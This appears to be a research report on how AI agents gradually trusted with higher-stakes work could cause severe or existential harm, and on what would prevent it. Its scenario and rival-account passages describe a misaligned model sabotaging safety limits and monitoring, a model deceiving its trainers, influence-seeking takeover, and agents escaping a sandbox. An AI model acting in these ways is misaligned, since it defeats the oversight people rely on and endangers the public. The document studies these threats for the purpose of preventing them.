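Better testing reduces the first part. Privileged access and speed mostly increase the second, because they give people fewer chances to step in. Shared faults, close links and irreversible actions mostly increase the third.

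The paper estimates that an automatic halt within five minutes, plus human approval for unusual orders, would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million. The main numbers in this estimate are assumptions, but the result is similar to the roughly $51 million that five minutes of trading would have cost if Knight's losses had built up at a steady rate.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that privileged access and the breakdown of ordinary controls were the important factors in both failures. An AI agent with the same access could do similar damage by mistake. The SEC likewise warned that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

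Copies of one model add a further danger because they can all fail at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a scheduling agent that fails on one day in 100. If the agents fail independently, about one hospital has trouble on an average day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If the agents are all copies of one model and the same unusual input makes them all fail, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day every hospital has trouble and none can take another's patients. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The copies also have about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 days without a failure, so the more dangerous arrangement could easily look safer.

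Links between systems can turn one failure into several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how communications depend on electricity, and emergency services and deliveries depend on communications. If a power cut takes down the phone network, repair crews can't coordinate, and the power stays off for longer. In network models, linked systems can be more fragile than the same systems on their own, but real infrastructure has backups and alternative suppliers that may stop a failure from spreading.

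Switching the AI off works if people notice the danger in time and can find every system involved, but it doesn't recover lost money or unsend a message. It may also cause harm if a hospital or an electricity company has no other way to do the work. Returning to an earlier version isn't always safe either, as Knight discovered when it removed its new code.

### Four dangerous domains

Stix and colleagues list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes uses. Knight's loss is a good reason to add finance. The following chains of events are hypothetical.

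Suppose several electricity companies let copies of one AI agent balance supply and demand without supervision, after it has done this well for years under supervision. During a heatwave, a data error makes a power shortage look like a surplus, and every copy responds by shutting down power stations. The grid fails across a region. Once the backup batteries at phone masts run out, repairs slow, and hospitals begin to run short of generator fuel. Engineers who know how to run the grid by hand could stop the failure from escalating, if the companies still employ enough of them.

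Several banks might use agents built on the same model to manage their investments. A false report about a large borrower leads all the agents to sell the same bonds. The price falls, and the agents treat the fall as evidence that the report is true, so they sell more. No alarm goes off because each bank stays within its own limits. Firms that borrowed against those bonds then have to raise cash immediately, and some can't. This chain is easier to interrupt than a blackout, because exchanges can halt trading and central banks can lend to firms in trouble.

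A military might first use an agent to schedule repairs, then to summarise intelligence, and finally to recommend responses in a crisis. The agent might then mistake a rival's exercise for preparations to attack, and recommend putting missiles on alert. The commanders have only minutes to decide, and the agent has been right hundreds of times, so they agree. The rival's agent detects the alert and recommends that its side do the same. Each step is a sensible response to the last, until one side fires. Before then, either side could break the chain by waiting or by contacting the other, but an attack can't be undone. This chain is more speculative than the others because commanders would have to rely on AI advice when they have the most reason to doubt it.

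In AI research, a failure may not cause harm until a later model is in use. Suppose an AI company has a model maintain the software that scores its safety tests, and the model accidentally introduces a bug that counts unfinished tests as passes. The scores rise slightly, as everyone expects from a better model. A more capable successor then passes tests it should have failed, and the company gives it wider access and the job of maintaining the tests. The successor's scores become the standard for the next model.

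Barrett and colleagues describe similar chains in which a misaligned model does this on purpose. In one, a model that helps to develop robots sets their safety limits slightly too loose. In a laboratory, the effect looks like ordinary variation between experiments, but the same settings could later be used in robots that work around people. The reviewers think such harm might take months or years to appear, by which time it would be hard to trace. Gaps in a company's activity logs are also hard to find, because the missing activity leaves no entry.

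### Handing over alignment research

A company that uses AI to test its next model has already delegated some alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would happen if people delegated nearly all of it. AI systems would build and align their more capable successors, manage outside threats such as other countries' AI projects, and make the strategic decisions.

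This would be the largest delegation because people would also hand over the means of deciding whether to trust AI. When a bank gives an agent more work, people outside the bank can still test the model and warn that it isn't safe. But if AI systems design the tests, interpret the results and decide when a successor is ready, a mistake in their judgement could affect every later system and all the work people give it.

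Alignment research is also especially hard to check, because nobody can easily test an argument about how a model far more capable than any existing one would behave. Redwood Research warns that delegating this work to AI in a rush would pose "huge risks". It still thinks rushed delegation is probably the best strategy available if people have very little time, because they will otherwise fall behind AI systems they can no longer control.

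The main hope it describes is that the first AI systems to take over wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were aligned and wise enough, they would make their successors more so, and the process would correct itself. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on those first systems. Suppose the first model has 100 serious flaws. If each generation has 20 percent fewer flaws than the one before, about 11 remain after ten generations, but if each has 20 percent more, there are about 619.

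Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this self-correction is possible, but unsure how it would work or how hard it would be. It tentatively estimates a more than 90 percent chance that the AI systems would manage the risks, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over competitors. But that estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the analysis mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently in tests. Redwood recommends handing the work over to AI systems only just capable enough to do it, since more capable ones would be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

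A company could also reach this point without deciding to, through the gradual over-reliance that Barrett and colleagues describe. It would then have made the largest delegation of all in small steps, without the preparation that Redwood Research recommends.

### From severe harm to existential catastrophe

None of the hypothetical chains ends in an existential catastrophe by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, dated October 2026, is useful here because it requires a credible path to an outcome that is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three such outcomes, and each needs its own explanation:

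- **Extinction.** People live all over the world and rely on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so something would have to kill even those who could survive the collapse of global institutions.
- **Irreversible collapse.** Survivors would have to be permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A recovery that takes centuries doesn't count.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** People might be alive and even prosperous, but would have lost their influence over the future and every realistic way to get it back.

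They also separate the chance of a global catastrophe from the chance of recovering from one. If C is a global catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after C has happened, then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The paper gives no estimates. For example, with invented numbers, if P(C) is 10 percent and Q is 95 percent, the first term is 0.5 percent. Evidence that agents can cause severe harm might raise an estimate of P(C) but has little bearing on Q. The last term covers cases with no sudden disaster, such as gradual disempowerment.

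The pathway could lead to a permanent catastrophe by three routes. In one, a misaligned system takes control. An organisation gives the system access to money, computers and other important systems because it has worked well, so it has less to seize for itself. It then acts against people and prevents them from regaining control, which is why the loss might be permanent. But this route requires a system with the aims and abilities to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, including people using other AI systems.

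Dependence could also become irreversible. Governments and companies might still have the legal right to switch their AI systems off, but no longer have anyone who could do the work instead. Switching them off would become harder each year as more of the old skills disappeared, so people might put up with a dangerous system for a long time. But the dependence would be permanent only if something also prevented people from training new experts or building a replacement, even over several decades.

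In the remaining route, one model weakens a company's tests or monitoring, by mistake or on purpose, with no other effect at first. A later, more capable model then has few safeguards to overcome. Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of a misaligned model disabling safeguards as medium to high, but this is their judgement and not a measured probability. For an existential catastrophe, the later model would still have to take control and keep it, so this route only makes the first one easier.

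The evidence is much stronger for the early links than for the last ones:

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fault does enormous damage within about an hour | Shown | It happened at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike |
| AI agents go beyond their limits and harm other organisations | Shown | Several did in 2026, including in the Hugging Face breach, though the harm was limited |
| A mistake by an AI agent causes severe harm | Plausible | Ordinary software has caused it, and agents can have similar access |
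| Copies of one model fail together at many organisations | Plausible | One update crashed millions of computers running the same program |
| A flawed model helps a dangerous successor pass its tests | Plausible | Agents have weakened monitoring at OpenAI, but no known successor has escaped detection as a result |
| A cascade of failures permanently ends civilisation | Conjecture | Network models can show how failures spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild |
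| Dependence on AI becomes permanent | Conjecture | Organisations can lose skills, but people can usually relearn them |
| A misaligned system takes control for good | Conjecture | No system has shown the ability to do it |

### Would people recover?

People usually recover from severe accidents, and often make the next one less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of catastrophe. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed standards and regulators to manage their dangers. People also recovered from the two software failures. The stock market survived Knight's trading, and most of the crashed computers were working again within days.

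But institutions can learn a lesson without applying it in time. In November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring firms like Knight to control the risks of automated trading. The SEC later found that Knight had been breaking the rule for more than a year. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI changes faster than they do.

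Recovery after the CrowdStrike outage depended on people and equipment that the fault hadn't affected. Staff could repair computers by hand, and many organisations' machines had never crashed. Recovery would be slower if the repair crews, their suppliers and the phone network all relied on the AI model that had failed. But only an extraordinary failure would prevent recovery altogether, by leaving nobody anywhere with the means to begin it.

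The objection is therefore strong against accidents. A software fault doesn't try to stop people from repairing it, and they can try again if the first repair fails. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could still trigger a loss of control even if researchers solved the alignment problem. That is a good reason to expect some severe accidents, but not permanent ones. War is a partial exception, because people could keep fighting long after switching off the AI system that started it.

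The objection is much weaker against a misaligned system that resists repair. Such a system could target backups, mislead investigators or wait until people had given it more power, so past recoveries from accidents are weak evidence of how people would fare against it. Honest mistakes alone can lead to severe harm through this pathway, but the most complete explanation of how it could lead to an existential catastrophe requires misalignment.

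## How does this account compare with other accounts of AI catastrophe?

This pathway probably leads to existential catastrophe only if the AI is misaligned, so this account can look like a slower version of better-known ones that start from misalignment. Other accounts describe people losing their influence without any AI seizing it, or people using AI as a weapon.

We can compare these accounts by asking the same questions of each. Does it require scheming, or a sudden jump in AI capabilities? How many AI systems and companies does it involve? Would people get warning shots? When would they lose control, and what would prevent it?

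This kind of catastrophe requires neither scheming AI nor a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and it can arise within one organisation or across thousands. Warning shots are likely because the stakes rise in steps. People lose control when a failure spreads faster than they can contain it, or earlier, when nobody is left who could take the work back from AI. Giving AI higher-stakes work only when the evidence supports it would prevent this.

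### Kinds of takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions about the future. Takeover stories differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and whether outer or inner alignment fails. In Christiano's 2021 story, outer alignment fails.

These features can combine in unexpected ways. In one fast story, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world between them. In a slow one, AI spreads through the economy for years, until one system buys more computers than its rivals, improves itself faster and defeats them all.

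The pathway is slow, but otherwise it could fit almost anywhere in this classification. It also includes cases outside the classification, such as an agent that causes a blackout by mistake without taking over anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a broader scheme that also covers accidents and misuse. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems involved and no single defining event, and doesn't specify how competent those systems are. Most versions of the pathway match that description, except that they often end in a single event.

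### Sudden takeover

The best-known rival account starts with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Within months or less, one system could be far more capable than all of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to have goals that nobody chose, and think people would get only one try at making it safe. They propose that governments stop anyone from building it.

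Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this kind of risk "decisive" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and contrasts it with self-balancing natural systems. Predators that multiply eventually run short of prey, but an AI that acquires more computers gets better at acquiring computers, so its growth has no natural limit.

A system that planned a takeover would have good reason to hide its plan. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a hypothetical model called Alex that understands how its developers train it. As long as people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe and deceiving people where their judgement is poor. If real models behaved like Alex, people might see few warning shots before a takeover.

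In another account, a company could lose control of a model before the model had any customers. That catastrophe wouldn't require the wider world to trust AI with anything, and releasing the model to customers in stages wouldn't help. Deploying AI on ever larger tasks and in riskier domains gives people many chances to stop, because each new task needs somebody's permission.

Both accounts can apply at once inside an AI company, because research is one of the tasks that people hand over to AI in steps. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines them. A fictional company gives AI agents more and more of its research, until progress is so fast that the staff can barely follow it. They then find evidence that their latest model is misaligned. In one of the two endings, the company carries on anyway, the government relies on the model's successors for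 economic and military work, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The company comes to depend on its agents through the gradual handover that the pathway describes, and the intelligence explosion leaves it little time to reconsider.

### Slow takeover

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He thinks much faster progress would lead to the same basic problems, but inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

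Part I concerns goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which one works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects AI to make people far better at the first kind of task than at the second. AI could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, for example by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. It could also make investors richer on paper while surrounding them with advisers who mislead them about what their money achieves.

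For a while, people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to reason about, so they find those by trial and error too. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and any country that slows down falls behind. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

This account differs from the deployment pathway because no system has to fail at its task. The harm comes from tasks that are poor substitutes for what people want, so a company could check every result against its target and still miss the problem. The two accounts combine when managers use those same targets to decide which systems deserve more responsibility.

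Part II begins with training, which keeps whatever kinds of system score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, because it gains influence by doing so. Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, an influence-seeking system has a reason to seem nice.

These systems make themselves useful at first, but they have less reason to cooperate once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disturbance puts others in situations unlike their training, and those fail too. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they would also face powerful systems they couldn't get rid of.

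Part II is the rival account most similar to this one. In both, AI systems perform well for a long time, dependence on them grows, and then a failure spreads. This account explains in more detail why organisations hand over the work and stop checking it, while Part II explains why the loss could be permanent.

In Part II, Christiano also gives a reason to worry about successful repairs. He thinks people may not pay for expensive precautions until they get a clear warning shot, and if they become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning. But a medium-sized failure could also leave people worse prepared for the next one if it damages the institutions that would have to respond.

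In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world described in Part I would last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and undo much of the damage. Once people could no longer undo it, he thought, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, but he considered it the last one in which people could have prevented the outcome.

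Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. In his "production web", companies automate all their work, including management, and trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from outside the web. They aim to produce as much as possible, and eventually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

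Critch calls the underlying process "agent-agnostic". Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the post, explains that in such cases we learn more from the roles in a market than from the choices of any particular firm. If a company tries to be careful by keeping human managers, and its products cost more as a result, its customers leave and a fully automated rival takes its place, no matter which company it is.

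Christiano and Critch disagree about how to prevent this kind of catastrophe. Christiano thinks a company run by well-aligned AI would not use its resources against its own shareholders, so he sees the story as one of misalignment and thinks the best remedy is to fix the AI. Critch thinks that in some cases it is more realistic to reduce the pressure to compete, through better institutions and oversight. Christiano's remedy looks sufficient if it stays cheap to check whether a company's AI is still aligned. If the checks become slow and expensive, any company that carries them out will fall behind its competitors, and Critch's remedy becomes more important.

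The same disagreement applies to the pathway. Its early steps are mostly decisions that individual organisations make, and a careful organisation can avoid them. If Critch is right about competition, a careful organisation protects itself for a while but doesn't protect everyone else.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could permanently erode human influence over the main systems of society. For example, a government that raises most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar process, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they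 need to survive.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI could be perfectly reliable, and the better it worked, the less anyone would need people. Checking its work more closely would hardly matter, though it would do a lot to stop the pathway described in this report. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's influence, which they think would take international coordination, regulation and major changes to society. The two accounts have a stage in common, because an organisation that can no longer manage without AI has lost some influence even if nothing ever goes wrong.

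*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI, or cause enough unrest to disrupt the investment and supplies that AI companies depend on. The same criticism applies to the pathway, since a severe accident could halt the expansion well before any existential catastrophe.

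Kasirzadeh's alternative to decisive risk is "accumulative" risk, the build-up of smaller disruptions. Interruptions are central to this account, which she illustrates with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and hackers can get into household devices almost at will. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

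Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

Her two kinds of risk also require different precautions. She compares the controls needed against decisive risk to those on nuclear weapons, with central monitoring of the most advanced AI. Accumulative risk would need many separate bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they monitor threats to the whole banking system. The pathway would need both kinds of precaution, because it can occur within one AI company or across many industries.

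Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, concentrates on how harms make one another worse. If H(A) is the harm that disinformation would cause by itself and H(B) is the harm from AI accidents by themselves, his claim is that:

H(A and B together) > H(A) + H(B)

The difference comes from society's ability to respond. AI could increase inequality and unrest, which weaken governments. A series of emergencies could exhaust the institutions that deal with them, as COVID-19 overstretched British hospitals. Rich people could escape much of the harm, for example by using private hospitals when public ones shut down, so they would have less reason to fix it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

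Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI systems aren't insatiable. Some of the harms he includes are accidents, such as connected systems all failing at once. This is very close to the pathway described in this report, but in his account the accidents needn't be enormous to cause a catastrophe, because other harms have already weakened society.

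A polycrisis could also make a takeover easier. If a few companies or governments hold most of the power and let AI use it on their behalf, the AI has less left to seize. Bales mentions that some people think the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power there was more concentrated. The pathway could similarly concentrate power if a few AI systems take over work that thousands of people used to do.

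These accounts have brought less capable AI into a debate that long centred on superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already argued that the debate should include existing systems. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely but need not cause it alone, and many of the pathway's early steps fit this description.

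### Deliberate misuse

Misuse differs from all these accounts because the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Bales discusses AI that helps with cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. He worries, for instance, that future language models could give a group the advice it needs to make a biological weapon.

When people misuse AI to cause harm, a more accurate and obedient AI is more dangerous. Misuse doesn't require an organisation to trust AI with its own work, and it can begin as soon as a model becomes available. Smaller attacks might serve as warnings, but a group could also succeed with a devastating weapon on its first attempt. The main defences are to limit who can use dangerous capabilities and to prepare for attacks, with better cybersecurity or faster detection of new diseases.

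Deploying AI on larger tasks and in riskier domains increases what an attacker can gain by tricking it. Someone who tricks a customer service agent may get a few email addresses, but someone who tricks an agent that runs a power grid could black out a region. The organisation that deployed the agent may have given it control of the grid because it made so few mistakes, but a low rate of mistakes in ordinary use is weak evidence of how the agent behaves when somebody is trying to fool it.

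Deploying AI in riskier domains could also help people who already hold power to misuse it. A general who wants to seize control of a country needs soldiers who will obey. If the army has replaced most of its soldiers with reliable machines, it has removed most of the people who might have refused.

### What researchers thought in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives some evidence of which accounts researchers once found most likely. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each possible cause. Of those 135 researchers, 75 replied.

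| Cause | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| A single hostile superintelligence takes over quickly | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| A war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

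The researchers disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every cause, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 percent or more, yet 96 percent of them gave at least one cause a probability of 10 percent or less. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain). Since entering the field, 69 percent had become less worried about the hostile superintelligence, although Clarke and colleagues note that some may have come to expect another catastrophe first.

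The survey didn't list this pathway as an option. Someone who feared it could have chosen either part of *What failure looks like*, war, or "something else", depending on how they thought it would end. In a comment on the survey, one of its authors acknowledged that the scenarios weren't clearly separate and called the results only "signposts".

The survey predates ChatGPT, today's agents and several of the accounts described here. AI Impacts, a research group, reports a larger survey in which the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 percent. But that figure combines all causes, so it doesn't show which account researchers now find most convincing.

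### A separate threat model, or the setting for the others?

In most of these accounts, people first give AI a large role in the world. It is therefore unclear whether the pathway is a threat model in its own right or only a description of how the world becomes vulnerable to other threats.

One argument for calling this pathway a setting is that something else causes the permanent loss, such as a system that seeks influence or a war between people. The pathway only explains why an AI system has access to a power grid or an army. The same series of decisions could also end well, since handing more work to an aligned and competent AI is just successful adoption. Christiano makes a similar point in his 2023 talk. He doesn't think it is inherently bad for the world to run on systems that only AI understands, and treats this mainly as the context in which a takeover might happen.

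Adding the risk from this pathway to the risk of a misaligned takeover would also count some catastrophes twice. Suppose seven out of 100 possible futures end in an existential catastrophe. In six of them a misaligned AI takes control, and in four of those six it succeeds only because organisations had gradually given it access to important systems. In the seventh, a well-meaning AI earns the military's trust and then causes a nuclear war by mistake. The pathway plays a part in five of these futures and a misaligned takeover in six, so adding them would give 11 catastrophes instead of seven.

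The case for a separate threat model is that it identifies different ways to prevent harm. In the same example, solving alignment would prevent every catastrophe except the nuclear war, or six of the seven, and stopping the unsafe expansion would prevent five. Limiting an agent's access is also the easiest precaution, and an organisation can do it today, before alignment is solved. A list of threats that included only misaligned AI would omit both the nuclear war and this precaution.

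If this account is right, serious failures should also tend to follow long periods of good results, in places where people had reduced their checks and raised the stakes. A sudden takeover could happen without any of this, and so could a biological attack by a small group with a newly released model. Because such catastrophes would contradict the account, it does more than describe a background to all AI catastrophes.

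When Wei Dai questioned *What failure looks like*, Christiano gave another reason for describing such a path separately. He wanted to show how things could go wrong with "business as usual", so that people who doubt there will be a sudden jump or a war wouldn't conclude that there is no risk. Wei Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the others. Both points apply to the pathway. It is easy to believe because its early steps are familiar, but that familiarity is no evidence for its last step.

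Whether this pathway is a separate threat model depends on the size of the catastrophe. For severe harm it is, because an aligned but unreliable agent could cause a billion-dollar accident even if none of the other threats were present. For an existential catastrophe, it mostly makes several other threats more dangerous, apart from rare cases such as an accidental nuclear war. Adding its probability to theirs would therefore be a mistake, but it still matters when deciding what to prevent.

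### The accounts compared

| Account | Does it need scheming? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Systems and companies | Warning shots | When people lose control | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The pathway** | No, but scheming makes it worse | No | One organisation or thousands | Likely, but people may repair only what they see | When a failure outruns them, or nobody can take the work back | Raising the stakes only as far as the evidence supports |
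| **Sudden takeover** | Usually | Yes | Usually one system at one company | Possibly few | When one system can defeat everyone else | Solving alignment first, or not building the system |
| ***What failure looks like*, Part I** | No | No | Many | Yes, but people disagree about what they mean | Gradually, with no clear moment | Better ways to pursue goals that are hard to measure |
| ***What failure looks like*, Part II** | Yes | No | Many | Perhaps only small ones | When many systems fail together in a crisis | Keeping influence-seeking out of AI, and depending on it less |
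| **Production web** | No | No | Many companies that trade with one another | Likely, but competition discourages a response | When companies no longer need people | Aligned AI, or limits on competition |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | No | No | Most of society | A slow decline more than accidents | Gradually, with no clear moment | Institutions that preserve people's influence |
| **Accumulative risk** | No | No | Many, in several sectors | Many smaller disruptions | When a shock hits a weakened society | Monitoring how harms combine across sectors |
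| **Polycrisis** | No, except in a takeover ending | No | Many | Many, but society is less able to respond | Depends on which ending follows | Spreading power more widely and protecting society's ability to respond |
| **Deliberate misuse** | No | No | One system may be enough | Smaller attacks are possible | When an attack succeeds or a group seizes power | Limits on access, and better defences |

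## What could stop the expansion before it becomes dangerous?

Raising the stakes only as far as the evidence supports would interrupt the pathway, but a busy manager can't easily apply such general advice. Several proposals would turn it into something more definite, and they interrupt different parts of the loop:

| Proposal | What it would interrupt | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits set by stakes** | A good record leads to riskier work | An agent's access depends on the harm it could do, however good its record |
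| **Safety cases** | A good record leads to riskier work | Somebody has to justify each new use before it begins |
| **Rules for taking back control** | People check less as trust grows | People check more, or take over, after errors |
| **Outside checks** | People repair the fault they can see and carry on | Outsiders look for the faults that insiders miss |
| **Law** | Organisations expand because their competitors do | Everyone has to meet the same minimum |

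### Limits set by stakes

Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* proposes restricting what an AI system can access. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, or how much of each it would need. An organisation can limit a system's access without settling either question.

It would start with the deployment context, meaning the task and the setting where the AI does it. An army might use one AI to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets, but only the second use is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could easily spread because the work is complex or leaves little time to respond.

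The organisation would then remove any affordances that the task doesn't need. Affordances are the things a system could use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a payment account. Finally, the organisation would restrict the system's permissions, which determine what the system may do with the affordances that remain. For example, an agent that needs to open a social media site might have permission only to read posts. Stix and colleagues would have the organisation repeat this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

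Limits of this kind stop a good record from leading to riskier work. Suppose the shop with the refund agent can afford to lose $1,000 a day. Each day, it could let the agent issue 20 $50 refunds or two $500 refunds without approval, but not 20 $500 refunds. Another 10,000 refunds without a mistake wouldn't raise the limit. But the shop could raise it by making mistakes easier to undo, for instance by holding each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

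Nobody has tested the whole framework. Past failures also show that setting a limit doesn't ensure it will work. Knight Capital's $2 million limit couldn't stop its trading, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed environment.

Stix and colleagues expect the framework to become harder to maintain because limits make AI less useful. A much more capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or get around the restrictions. They therefore think organisations will also need close monitoring and emergency plans.

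Cost could sometimes discourage the expansion. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring makes AI more expensive to use for critical work, so a person may be cheaper. But this restrains only organisations that pay for the monitoring, because AI will still be cheaper for those that skip it.

### Safety cases for each new use

Limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but an organisation that wants to give it riskier work also needs a reason to think it will do that work safely. A safety case is meant to provide that reason, but only for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an argument for deploying a system "in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment. On these definitions, an existing model needs a new argument when a company gives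 it a new kind of work.

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how difficult this is in practice. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also identifies several gaps.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or had only written it as research. If it was only research, even a fatal flaw in the argument would not have stopped the deployment.

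The case also covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, what for, or under what oversight. Internal deployment could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model could therefore go from writing one team's documentation to changing the software behind Search without anyone having to revise the case.

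It was also unclear how long the case would remain valid. If one model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind's policy is to assume that models it develops before the next regular test will too. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine the case, such as situational awareness, because these abilities make AI more useful. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

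A better case for the refund agent might cover refunds of up to $50 in one shop for six months, with one version of the model and a check that compares every refund with an order. It would lapse early if the shop changed the model or a false refund got past the check. The manager couldn't use it to justify $500 refunds.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a safety case, but not that filling the gaps would prevent accidents. Developers who write their own safety cases also have a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. A well-written argument can't replace missing evidence, so a developer writing an honest safety case for the most dangerous work would often conclude that the agent needs independent safeguards or shouldn't do the work.

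Thorough reviews also take a lot of staff time, about four person-months for this one. A company that reviewed 100 new uses for its agents this thoroughly in a year would need about 33 full-time reviewers. It would probably have to reserve full reviews for high-stakes uses, which somebody would have to identify correctly.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Safety cases made that early would cover training and testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But nobody can foresee all of a model's uses before training it, so each new use would still need its own safety case.

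### Rules for taking back control

Once an agent has started the work, somebody has to decide when to check it more closely or take over. Yan and colleagues built their simulation to study this decision. They assume that each error makes further errors more likely for a while, and that checking weakens this effect. In a simplified version with one kind of error, the error rate at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + (1 − c) × Σ A e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

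Here μ is the agent's normal error rate, and c is how thoroughly people check, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as thoroughly as possible). Each past error, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by A, and β determines how quickly that effect fades. The formula adds up the effects of all past errors.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, each error raises that rate by 0.4, an effect that halves every hour, and nobody is checking. The agent made one error just now, one an hour ago and one two hours ago. Its error rate is now 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 an hour, eight times the normal rate. If each error costs $1,000, the expected loss has risen from $100 to $800 an hour.

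Suppose also that a person could do the work almost without errors for $300 an hour more than the agent costs. The person should take over now. After nearly two hours without an error, the agent's expected loss would fall below $300 an hour, and the person could hand the work back to the agent.

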